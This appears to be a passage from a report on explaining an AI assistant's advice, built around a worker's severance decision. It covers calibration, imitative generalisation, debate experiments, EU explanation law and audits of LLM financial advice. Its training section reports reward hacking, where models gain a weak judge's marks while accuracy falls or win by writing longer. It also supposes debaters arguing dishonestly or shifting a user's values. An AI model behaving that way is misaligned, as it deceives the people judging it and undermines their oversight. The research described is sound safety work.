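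Researchers could collect many of the forecasts behind advice like "you should accept" and compare them with what happened, even though the advice itself is not a prediction. For example, the assistant might give a 70% chance that Maria would find a new job within a year of leaving.

### Calibration

An adviser is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose three advisers each forecast how likely the same 100 people, who have all taken a package, are to find work within a year. Fifty of these people care for a sick relative. Within the year, 25 of the 50 carers and 45 of the 50 others find work.

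| Adviser | Forecast of finding work | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for everyone | Yes | 0.21 |
| B | 50% for carers, 90% for the others | Yes | 0.17 |
| C | 90% for everyone | No | 0.25 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the person finds work and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Adviser A's score is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. Adviser C does no better than someone who says 50% every time.

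Advisers A and B are both calibrated, but B is more useful to Maria. If she is caring for her husband, her chance is closer to 50%, and A's forecast is 20 points too high for her. An adviser can therefore have a good average record and still be seriously wrong about people in her situation.

Small samples are another problem. If the true rate is 70%, chance would often move the observed figure by four or five points in a sample of 100 people, and by ten points in a sample of 20. A short record therefore can't distinguish a well-calibrated adviser from a rather poor one. Maria's combination of age, occupation and family circumstances may be too unusual for anyone to find even 20 close matches.

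Even perfect forecasts wouldn't be enough to determine what she should do. Suppose she has an even chance of finding work, and everything else about the two options is certain. She should accept if, compared with staying, she would gain more by finding work than she would lose by not finding it. The sizes of that gain and loss depend on her values, which can't be found in employment statistics.

### Imitative generalisation

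The researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different approach in *Learning the Prior* (2020), which Beth Barnes developed in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021). Instead of asking people to trust what a model has learned from its data, developers would search for a readable statement of what the data teach. People would then use the statement to make their own judgements. The method has five steps:

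1. Collect cases whose outcomes are known, such as people who refused a package and what happened to them.
2. Have a program propose a text, z, that describes general facts about the world.
3. Ask people how plausible z is, and how probable each known outcome would be if z were true.
4. Keep changing z to increase its total score on both questions.
5. Give the best z to people and ask them to judge new cases with its help.

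The score in step 4 is:

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here x is a case and y is its outcome, and people supply all the probabilities. People would take far too long to judge every candidate text and every case, so developers would train models to imitate their judgements. The method gets its name because the model imitates how people would generalise, instead of generalising in its own unknown way.

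Barnes uses pictures of dogs to illustrate the problem. If every husky in the training data stands on snow, an ordinary model may learn to recognise snow and then fail on a husky in a field. A person choosing between written descriptions would prefer one that described the animal over one that described the snow.

An equivalent case for Maria might involve 50 people who refused a package, all over 55 and at shrinking companies. Forty lost their jobs within two years. The next table shows scores for three possible statements, with invented plausibility ratings and natural logarithms.

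| Statement z | Plausibility | Log plausibility | Fit to the 50 cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all people who refuse lose their jobs within two years | 20% | −1.6 | −34.7 | −36.3 |
| People over 55 who refuse have an 80% chance of losing their jobs | 1% | −4.6 | −25.0 | −29.6 |
| People at shrinking companies who refuse have an 80% chance of losing their jobs | 4% | −3.2 | −25.0 | −28.2 |

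The last two statements fit the data equally well. The choice between them matters to Maria because they have different implications for a 58-year-old at a growing company. People's general knowledge of how companies behave favours the statement about shrinking companies, but only by a factor of four. Maria could read both statements, see that the choice is uncertain, and ask about her employer's finances.

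Such a text could help to justify the assistant's advice, but it would explain the advice only if the assistant had relied on it.

The most obvious difficulty is length. A text that captured everything useful in a large training corpus might be enormous. Even a summary a thousandth as long as DeepSeek's corpus would take about 209 years to read. Christiano and Barnes expected people to need AI help to assess a text of that size, but people would then need some reason to trust the AI helpers.

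Some knowledge may also be hard to put into words, as when a doctor recognises an illness from a scan but can't say how. A search for texts that people find plausible could turn up ones that are persuasive without being true. Both posts describe a research proposal rather than a tested method, so it is unknown how serious these problems would be in practice.

### Debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a way to check a claim without reading all the evidence for it. Two copies of a model give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and chooses a winner. Training rewards each copy for winning, so each should learn to point out the other's errors.

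One example is a holiday recommendation. One copy of the model suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination in the world, because the argument has narrowed to a question about passports.

Debate can narrow some disputes very quickly. Suppose Maria's assistant claims that 60% of the people in its training corpus who refused a package soon lost their jobs, and a second model disputes the count:

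1. The assistant divides the corpus into two halves and states the count for each.
2. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The opponent chooses a half to dispute.
3. The assistant divides that half in two, and the process repeats.
4. When one document is left, the judge reads it and checks the assistant's claim about it.

Each round halves the documents in dispute, so a corpus of three billion needs at most 32 rounds. The judge reads only one document, yet the assistant can't defend a false total if its opponent always picks a half with a wrong count. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle a much larger class of problems through debate than by checking one side's argument.

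The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a program as the judge, which had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them.

A count is unusually easy to split into parts. An argument about whether Maria's job is secure might have hundreds of linked steps, and neither debater might know which one is wrong. A dishonest model could produce such an argument deliberately. Theorists have proposed forms of debate that should reduce this problem, but these forms also depend on assumptions about what the debaters can work out.

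### Experiments with human judges

The main comparison in these experiments is with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for whichever answer the researchers assign it, right or wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 121 claims about COVID-19. The 68 judges included equal numbers with mainstream and sceptical views. Each judge read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o and could ask questions. Carro and colleagues ran a larger study on lesser-known scientific topics, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued in turns of up to 100 words. They recruited 507 people across five conditions, and each person judged only one case.

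| Study and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, although Carro and colleagues' judges ended only moderately above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining people's verdicts after a debate worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate brought no further benefit.

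Consultancy, in which a judge hears from only one adviser, shows how much influence that adviser can have. Rahman and colleagues recorded 140 sessions in which the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge was still right at the end of only 49.3% of them. Judges' confidence was also less reliable after consultancy than after debate, with Brier scores of 0.335 and 0.231 respectively. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25.

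The researchers made the adviser in the consultancy sessions argue for the wrong answer about half the time, so the results don't show how people would do with an adviser that is usually right. Judges were correct 83.9% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37.4% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, based on the session counts that Rahman and colleagues report. At those rates, people with an adviser that was right 70% of the time would be about as accurate as people who judged a debate. Debate is therefore most valuable when the adviser is often wrong, or when nobody knows how often it is wrong, as with Maria's question.

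### Experiments with AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI models to judge debates. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models they tested this way showed no significant change.

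*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, another criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Compared with letting only the proposer argue, adding the critic helped in three of the five combinations of models tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the other two. The explanation is sensible, but five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

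Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If this also holds for ordinary advice, Maria could get most of the benefit by asking a capable model from another company to criticise the recommendation once, then checking the facts it disputes. The experiments used problems with definite answers, so applying the result to ordinary advice is only a reasonable guess.

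Debate may also improve an adviser during training. A model that learns from an AI judge can learn to get high marks for wrong answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its marks kept rising. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

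### Falsehoods that win

Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won almost every debate by writing more and more, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. They think training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

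Carro and colleagues found a related weakness in their panels of AI judges. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those in a minority with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels of seven, the right answer had the advantage: minority judges gave it up 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. False arguments may have been more persuasive among the copies, or, as Carro and colleagues point out, the judges instructed to hold false beliefs may have followed their instructions more firmly.

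We also can't infer much from the experiments with people about debaters far more capable than the judge. An employment lawyer might notice a misleading statistic that both Maria and a weaker AI critic would miss. If advice depends on a pattern that only one model can detect, no opponent can challenge that advice effectively.

### Disputes with no fact to check

All these experiments used questions with a correct answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy. Maria's question only partly has a correct answer. In the holiday debate, a judge can find out how long a passport takes to arrive, but no document will settle whether the user should prefer mountains to beaches. Similarly, someone has to choose the quantity P before Karnofsky's tool can maximise it.

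A debate could still help Maria by separating the two kinds of disagreement. The debaters might agree that she has an even chance of finding work and that her mortgage would become hard to pay after 18 months. They would then disagree only about how she weighs that risk against a free year, and she is the best judge of that.

Training could undermine this division of labour. If a debater's reward depends only on Maria's verdict, it gets the same reward for persuading her to care less about the house as for correcting a false figure. She could guard against this by writing down what matters most to her before reading either side. If her priorities changed during the debate, she would then have to decide whether she had learned something about her situation or had only been swayed by persuasive wording.

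## What an explanation would have to show

An adequate explanation of the "yes" has to cover both what produced the advice and whether the advice is good. Deleting a note can show Maria that it influenced her assistant, but not whether a claim about the job market is true. A debate can expose a false claim about the job market, but it may not reveal the note's influence. The table lists six demands on an explanation, each with a test that a bad one would fail. The tests are needed because a language model can write a convincing explanation of almost anything.

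| Demand | Explanation or justification? | How an account could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which of the person's facts changed the advice | Explanation | Someone removes a named fact and the answer doesn't move as predicted |
| 2. Which general claims about the world it rests on, with evidence | The claims are explanation, the evidence is justification | The source doesn't support the claim, or the advice stays the same when the claim is false |
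| 3. Whose goals and trade-offs it assumes | Both | People with opposite priorities get the same advice |
| 4. How uncertain it is, and what the next best option was | Justification | The forecasts are badly calibrated, or someone finds a better option |
| 5. How much remains unexplained | Explanation | Facts that the account left out turn out to matter |
| 6. What new fact would reverse it | Both | Someone supplies the fact and the advice stays the same |

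### Which of her facts changed the advice

Maria can check all 40 notes, but she needs to know which errors would matter. The explanation should name the influential notes and give the size of each effect. In the running example, the assistant says "yes" 70% of the time with the early-retirement note and 60% without it. An explanation that includes this effect would be wrong if a tester removed the note and the figure stayed at 70%.

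A provider that can read token probabilities needs 41 queries to test every note separately, one with the full record and 40 that each leave out one note. If the assistant writes a chain of thought before answering, the provider has to repeat each query, because the answer depends partly on the chain.

The hardest facts to test are those the model infers from the user's message instead of reading from stored data. Maria's wording may suggest that she is tired of her job, and the model can respond to that as readily as to a stored note saying so. A tester can rewrite her question in neutral language and compare the answers, but a rewrite changes many things at once. An explanation can therefore be exact about the stored facts but only approximate about what the model inferred from her message.

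### Which general claims it rests on

Maria needs to see what the assistant has learned about people who are 58, not just that her age raised the probability of "yes". The claim has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false, such as "People who lose a job at 58 take about a year to find another" rather than "The job market is tough for older workers".

The claim then has to pass two tests:

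1. Someone who hasn't seen the advice reads the cited source and judges whether it supports the claim, for people of her age and in her country.
2. A tester tells the assistant in a new conversation that the claim is false, and checks whether the advice changes. The tester also tries an irrelevant correction, in case the model changes its answer whenever a user contradicts it.

The first test concerns justification and the second concerns explanation. A claim can pass one and fail the other.

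The advice may come from a pattern in the weights that can't be put into words. If so, a model that has to state the claims behind its advice will make some up. The provider should then present any claims the evidence supports as reasons for accepting, without suggesting that they produced the "yes".

### Whose goals and trade-offs it assumes

A recommendation to accept depends on the values assigned to a free year, a paid-off house and a steady salary. Maria may accept every fact and still disagree with those values.

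Kolářová and Schmude describe a food-donation service whose designers let the people affected choose its priorities, such as income and travel time. Those people became more willing to accept the results, even when a donation went to someone else. Their acceptance doesn't prove that the priorities were right, but they could at least see which priorities they were accepting.

To test a statement of goals, someone can ask Maria's question twice, once adding that time matters more to her than money and once adding the reverse. If the answers are the same, the stated goals probably had little influence. They can also estimate how the assistant trades pay against free time, without knowing whether that trade-off came from Maria's notes or from the people who rated answers during training. They can lower the package by a month's pay at a time until the chance of a "yes" falls below 50%, then repeat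 this with different amounts of free time to see how much pay the assistant treats a free month as worth.

But Maria may not have settled on a trade-off for the assistant to match. People often work out what they want while they are deciding, and an explanation that assigns her a set of priorities could lead her to adopt them. The assistant would reduce this risk by showing its advice under two different sets of priorities, though its answer would be longer.

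### How uncertain it is, and what came second

The 70% in the running example is how often the assistant says "yes", not the chance that accepting is the right decision. An assistant could say "yes" every time even if both choices were equally likely to be right, so Maria needs a separate estimate of how each choice is likely to turn out.

She also needs to know the next best option and how far behind it was. If staying in her job is nearly as good, she loses little by following a strong preference to stay. If it is much worse, she should think harder before rejecting the advice.

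Testing the probabilities takes many cases, so it is a task for an audit. The ranking of options is easier to test. Maria can ask another company's assistant for the best alternative and compare it with the recommendation, judging both by the goals she has already agreed to. If the alternative meets those goals better, the first assistant missed a better option.

No single outcome can show that a probability was wrong. If the assistant gives Maria's job a 60% chance of ending within two years, that estimate could be right whether or not the job ends. For one decision, a threshold is often more useful. Maria can compare the earlier threshold of two and a half years with what she knows about her employer, without settling on an exact probability.

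### How much remains unexplained

An account that names three facts can look complete when it isn't. Suppose one note raises the probability of "yes" by 10 points and 20 other notes raise it by one point each. Naming only the first note would be accurate but leave out two-thirds of the effect. Kolářová and Schmude point out that technical explanations are always selective, which makes it easy to pick flattering facts.

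Removing all the unnamed notes at once would show the gap. Steerling-8B, the model with a concept layer, has a stricter coverage condition because the explanation itself has to include an account of what it leaves out.

Nobody can calculate the total share of an ordinary assistant's advice that is unexplained. The provider can measure the effect of Maria's notes by comparing the answers with and without them, but it has no natural comparison for the effect of training, because an untrained model gives no advice. A figure such as "85% explained" would therefore be misleading unless the provider also specified what it was a percentage of. The provider can instead describe in words what it tested and what it didn't.

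### What new fact would reverse it

Maria may learn something new before she has to reply to her employer. If she knows which facts would change the advice, she can look for them and ask again if she finds one. A tester can check the explanation by supplying one of those facts in a new conversation and seeing whether the advice changes. The tester then supplies a slightly weaker version of the fact to see whether the stated threshold is roughly right.

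This test also shows whether the stated reasons match the process that produced the advice. On the earlier figures, the advice should change from "accept" to "refuse" if Maria is guaranteed three more years of work. If the assistant still says "accept" when she is guaranteed five, it isn't relying on the calculation, though the calculation may be a good argument.

Many different changes in the facts could reverse almost any piece of advice, so a provider could meet this demand with a useless one. "Refuse if your employer doubles your salary" is probably right but unhelpful. The account should give the smallest change that Maria could realistically discover before her deadline, though this still leaves room for judgement. A lender might refuse to publish its thresholds in case applicants tailor their answers to them, but Maria has little reason to do that, since she would only be deceiving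 herself.

### An answer that meets the demands

The following answer uses the invented figures from earlier sections and an invented survey. It assumes Maria would work until 65.

> I recommend accepting the package, but it is a close decision. Your age and a note that you are thinking about early retirement made this answer more likely. In tests, "yes" fell from 70% of replies to 60% without the note, and to 34% without either item, so you may want to check that the note is correct. The calculation assumes that your present job would last about two more years, that you would need a year to find another, and that the new job would pay 60% of your salary. The attached survey supports the last two figures for people in their late fifties. There is no good evidence for the first, so it would help to ask about your employer's finances. The comparison counts only income up to age 65, and leaves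 out free time and how much you enjoy your work. On these figures, accepting leaves you about ten weeks' pay better off than staying, which is the next best option. If your job ended in six months, you would gain about ten months' pay by accepting. If it lasted five years, you would lose a year's pay. The tests covered your stored notes but did not show how training shaped this answer, and that influence may be large. The advice would change to "refuse" if you had a written guarantee of three more years' work, or if the package were worth nine months' pay or less.

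The ten weeks come from the formula used earlier. Accepting brings in 4.6 years' pay, and staying for two years brings in 3.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. The difference of 0.2 years is a little over ten weeks.

The note about early retirement raises the probability of "yes" by 10 points but is not part of the calculation. Maria can see this mismatch because the answer contains both an explanation and a justification. She can delete the note, keep the calculation and decide for herself whether two years is a reasonable guess.

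The assistant couldn't reliably write this answer from its own impression of its reasons. The provider's software would have to run the tests and pass the results to the model, and someone would have to check the survey. The reversals also need testing, because the calculation supports them but the model may not follow the calculation.

A fluent answer that meets none of the demands is much easier to produce:

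> Accepting is the right choice for you at this stage of life. You have worked hard for many years, and you deserve time to focus on what matters. A year's pay gives you a strong cushion, and many people in your position say leaving was the best decision they ever made. Change can feel daunting, but your experience will serve you well.

Maria can't learn from this answer which facts affected the advice or what would change it. "Many people in your position" has no source, and "what really matters" implies that her job doesn't. The answer would seem to fit a colleague with a different mortgage, family and career just as well. In the experiments on reliance, giving people reasons made them more likely to follow advice but not much better at spotting errors, so the confident tone could do real harm.

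### Completeness and comprehension

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns how much a person needs to know about an automated assessment. A mobile phone company refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had found that she was a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, even though its assessment had led to the refusal.

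A court in Vienna appointed an expert to decide what CK needed. The expert's minimum list was long:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation.

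The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be a concise and intelligible enough explanation. It also held that a company must explain its process even when that process is complicated. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person affected can understand which of her data the system used.

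Both sides had a point. CK couldn't have tested "equal weighting" without more detail, and the phrase was hard to reconcile with the refusal. Yet a formula probably wouldn't have helped most people understand the decision. A language model's full computation is far harder to understand than a credit formula. Printing all the weights of DeepSeek-V4 would disclose the entire computation, but Maria would learn nothing from it about her severance package.

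A short account with a fuller record behind it can ease the conflict. The short account should include the facts that had the largest effect and link each claim to the test or source that supports it. Maria would read the one-page account and follow a link if something looked wrong, while an expert could compare it with the full record.

This doesn't fully remove the conflict. If 30 small influences produced the advice together, no short list of causes would be accurate. The honest summary would be that no single fact decided the matter, which may disappoint Maria. Adding two or three convincing causes would make the account easier to understand but false.

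### Why different people need different accounts

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski on how people's other rights determine what they need to see. Someone with a right to correct errors has to be able to see them, and someone with a right against discrimination has to know which factors a decision used. The same reasoning helps decide who should receive which account of the assistant's advice.

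Maria can correct her record, reject the advice or ask for better terms, so she needs the six items in a form she can act on. The developer needs much more detail because it can repair the system. To fix the early-retirement error, its engineers have to find out why the memory software recorded a question about her sister as Maria's own plan, and whether the model gives such notes too much weight. A list of activations might help the engineers but would be useless to Maria.

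A regulator has to find out whether the same fault affects thousands of people and whether the explanations they receive are true. For that, it needs access to test results and sometimes to confidential material. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU held that a company can't refuse to explain just because an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The company must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Under a similar arrangement for training data, an authority could examine the forum posts that shaped Maria's advice without showing her the writers' debts and illnesses, provided it had staff who could interpret the results.

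Tajouri and colleagues distinguish expert explanations, which help people debug and validate a model, from popularised ones, which are meant to justify decisions or build trust. A company that writes an AI adviser's short account to build trust has a reason to leave out the close margin and the doubtful note. The short account should therefore show Maria where the advice is weak, so that she can distrust it there, and a regulator should be able to check the account against the developer's records.

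Even with a good account, Maria shouldn't be responsible for policing the assistant. Kolářová and Schmude argue that institutions should judge whether automated systems are legitimate. They compare leaving that judgment to individuals with cookie notices, which make people responsible without giving them an easy way to act on it. Many people stop paying attention and give up their rights. Requiring an explanation to meet all six demands for every minor recommendation could have the same effect, so it makes sense to reserve the full account for decisions that are expensive or hard to undo.

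### What European data protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives a person the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on her or affect her in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, she can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

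Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court compared the word "meaningful" across the law's official languages. In some versions the word mainly conveys usefulness, in others relevance or importance, and in English and German it can also imply that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that people have a genuine right to an explanation, chiefly so that they can contest a decision effectively.

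For credit profiles like CK's, a court may find it enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the sixth demand. This also supports the use of counterfactual explanations, provided they describe the procedure actually applied and are not merely a model's guess.

The CJEU's earlier *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, dealt with companies that supply a score but leave the final decision to others. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

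The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because the lender had made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't have SCHUFA's information.

The Court of Justice closed the gap for cases like this one. The law firm Michalsons reports the Court's ruling that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The ruling depended on how people used the score, regardless of what SCHUFA called it.

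### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, applies when a *deployer*, an organisation or person using an AI system under its authority, bases a decision on the system's output. The system must have a high-risk use listed in Annex III, with one category excepted. The decision must also significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

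She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 can apply even when a human manager makes the final choice, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. Article 86 applies only where other European Union law doesn't already provide the same right.

In June 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, that postponed the rules for classifying and controlling Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not change Article 86, so the right to an explanation still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't yet apply. On the most natural reading, the right formally exists in October 2026 but will have little practical effect before December 2027.

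Even then, under the amended Article 111, the Act generally applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before that date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation for an old, unchanged system.

The table compares both laws with the six demands.

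| Demand | GDPR, as the Court interprets it | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that changed the advice | Which personal data the system used | Only if they are among the main elements of the decision |
| Claims about the world, with evidence | The principles actually applied, but no duty to show that they are sound | The main elements, with no express duty to give evidence |
| Goals and trade-offs | The rationale or criteria, in simple terms | Not mentioned |
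| Uncertainty and next best option | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| How much remains unexplained | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| What would reverse it | How far different data would have changed the result, which a court may accept as enough | Not mentioned |

Both laws are stronger on explanation than on justification. Tajouri and colleagues find no explicit duty to justify decisions in either, although the AI Act refers to the related idea of accountability. A lender could therefore accurately explain that it gave a fact great weight without showing that the fact predicts whether people repay loans. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may forbid some criteria, but that doesn't amount to a general duty to give good reasons.

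BEUC, a consumer group, wants official guidelines to interpret Article 86 broadly. It argues that an explanation should let people recognise a possible breach of the law and complain about it, and that companies should provide one without being asked. A company that refused would have to give reasons within a short deadline. Courts and regulators may not adopt these proposals.

### Why Maria's advice may fall outside these laws

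If Maria's employer had used an AI system to choose which staff to offer packages, she might eventually have a right to an explanation under Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists employment among the Annex III areas. The advice she requested from her own assistant is a different case, though it may matter more to her future.

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions that someone is subject to. The assistant's "yes" has no legal effect, and Maria can ignore it. Article 15(1)(h) refers to the same decisions. Its wording, "at least in those cases", may encourage companies to explain more, but the Court's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet concerned automated decisions under Article 22.

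SCHUFA could support a wider reading, though neither judgment goes that far. Maria's situation has the same gap that worried the German court, since she makes the decision without knowing how the assistant reached its advice, and the provider has that information but doesn't make the decision. If users almost always followed an assistant's advice, someone could argue that the advice was in practice the decision. But the ruling concerns a third party that receives a score and uses it to decide on a contract with the person scored, whereas Maria is using advice about herself to make her own choice. Extending the ruling to her would be a considerable step.

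Article 86 is an even poorer fit, because it requires a deployer to have taken the decision. The definition of "deployer" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity, so Maria isn't the deployer of her own assistant. The company that provides it hasn't decided anything about her job. Article 86 also requires a high-risk system, which a general-purpose assistant may not be.

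This limit is defensible because these laws protect people from decisions that others make about them, and Maria is free to say no. Requiring a full explanation of every suggestion could also make casual advice slow and expensive. But being free to refuse doesn't help her notice a hidden error, and she may rely on the assistant because she can't judge the question alone.

Other laws may fill part of the gap. BEUC mentions the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in connection with AI-driven decisions that involve misleading or aggressive practices. It is uncertain whether the directive would cover an assistant's false account of its own reasons.

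Maria still has a GDPR right to access her personal data, whether or not an automated decision was made about her. The CJEU explains that people can use this right to check that their data are correct and then ask for corrections or deletion. She could obtain the 40 notes, find the one about early retirement and have it removed. But she has no clear legal right to learn that the note had made the assistant more likely to tell her to give up her job.

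## Auditing the advice

Maria may have no legal right to learn what influenced her assistant's answer, but other people can test the assistant. An *audit* is a systematic test of an adviser by someone who doesn't have to rely on the adviser's account of itself. The auditor could be a university, a regulator, a consumer group or a company that the developer hires.

Some faults appear only when an auditor compares many answers. Maria's assistant might name her mortgage as one of its reasons and still give nearly the same advice to people who have no mortgage. She couldn't see that from her own conversation, and she also can't tell whether the mistaken note in her record was a rare accident. If 2% of all notes attributed another person's plans to the user, and these errors fell at random, a user with 40 notes would have a 55% chance of having at least one (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Deleting Maria's note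 would leave the errors in other users' records.

### Which facts drive the advice

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, audited investment advice, which the law expects to suit the client's full circumstances. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in ten ways, including age, income, debt, attitude to risk and how long they planned to invest. Among real people, age and savings tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them an adviser is responding to. Ross and Lo kept age, income and savings almost unrelated to each other by using *Latin hypercube sampling*, which spreads a sample evenly over the range of every characteristic.

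Four OpenAI models each divided every client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven classes. For each OpenAI model and class, they fitted one surrogate model to all the clients. The surrogate used a client's characteristics to predict the percentage of the client's money that went to that class.

The surrogate gives each characteristic a share of the total importance. To measure how far the advice depends on only a few characteristics, Ross and Lo squared the shares and added them up:

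FC = Σ sⱼ²

FC stands for feature concentration, and sⱼ is the share of characteristic *j*. FC would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for ten equally important characteristics and 1 if a single characteristic determined everything.

The client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88.2% of the importance in determining what percentage GPT-4o put into equities (company shares). The square of 0.882 is 0.778, and the whole index was 0.780, so everything else about the client added only about 0.002 to the index. Ross and Lo call this *heuristic collapse*. A model can discuss a client's whole profile when explaining its advice and still base the allocation on one or two facts.

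| Model | Share of risk tolerance in equity allocations | The same, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

GPT-5.4 used more of the client's information than GPT-4o did, but risk tolerance still outweighed all the other characteristics combined. Its 55.3% share contributes only 0.31 to the index.

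Web search cut risk tolerance's share in GPT-4o's allocations to cash and savings from 82.4% to 42.1%, but it made much less difference to equities. Ross and Lo write that search raised GPT-4o's index for equities by 16%, but their table contradicts this, because the index can't exceed 0.69 when the largest share is 80.8%. Search also led all four models to spread clients' money more widely, while the three GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios. Ross and Lo suggest that these models found the same current products for everyone. The prompt required the models to search, and they almost never did so when search was optional.

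A high index isn't always a fault. For tax-advantaged accounts, the most important fact was whether the client was saving for education, which had an 83.8% share for GPT-4o. That class included a college savings plan, so it was reasonable for the models' advice to depend on that fact.

The index also means little if the surrogate predicts the allocations badly. The surrogate accounted for about 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's equity allocations, which is a good fit, but fits were poorer elsewhere. The study covered one company's models and used synthetic clients. Keeping the clients' characteristics unrelated can produce unrealistic clients, such as a 25-year-old with eight million dollars in savings. Ross and Lo recommend repeating the test with profiles from real financial data.

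People also disagree about whether heavy reliance on risk tolerance is wrong. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and concluded that the models could generally give suitable advice. Ross and Lo report that Fieberg's team saw the same reliance and considered it broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory. In the simplest version of that theory, all investors hold the same mix of risky assets, and their risk tolerance determines how much of their money they put into it.

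Ross and Lo respond that suitability depends on a client's capacity for risk as well as her willingness to take it. A client who needs her money next year may be willing to risk it but unable to afford a loss. An earlier study by Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023) found that the portfolios GPT-4 recommended depended little on how long the client planned to invest. For a 58-year-old who might soon have to live on her savings, Ross and Lo have the better argument. But the index can't settle the matter, because it measures how concentrated the advice is, and people have to decide how concentrated it should be.

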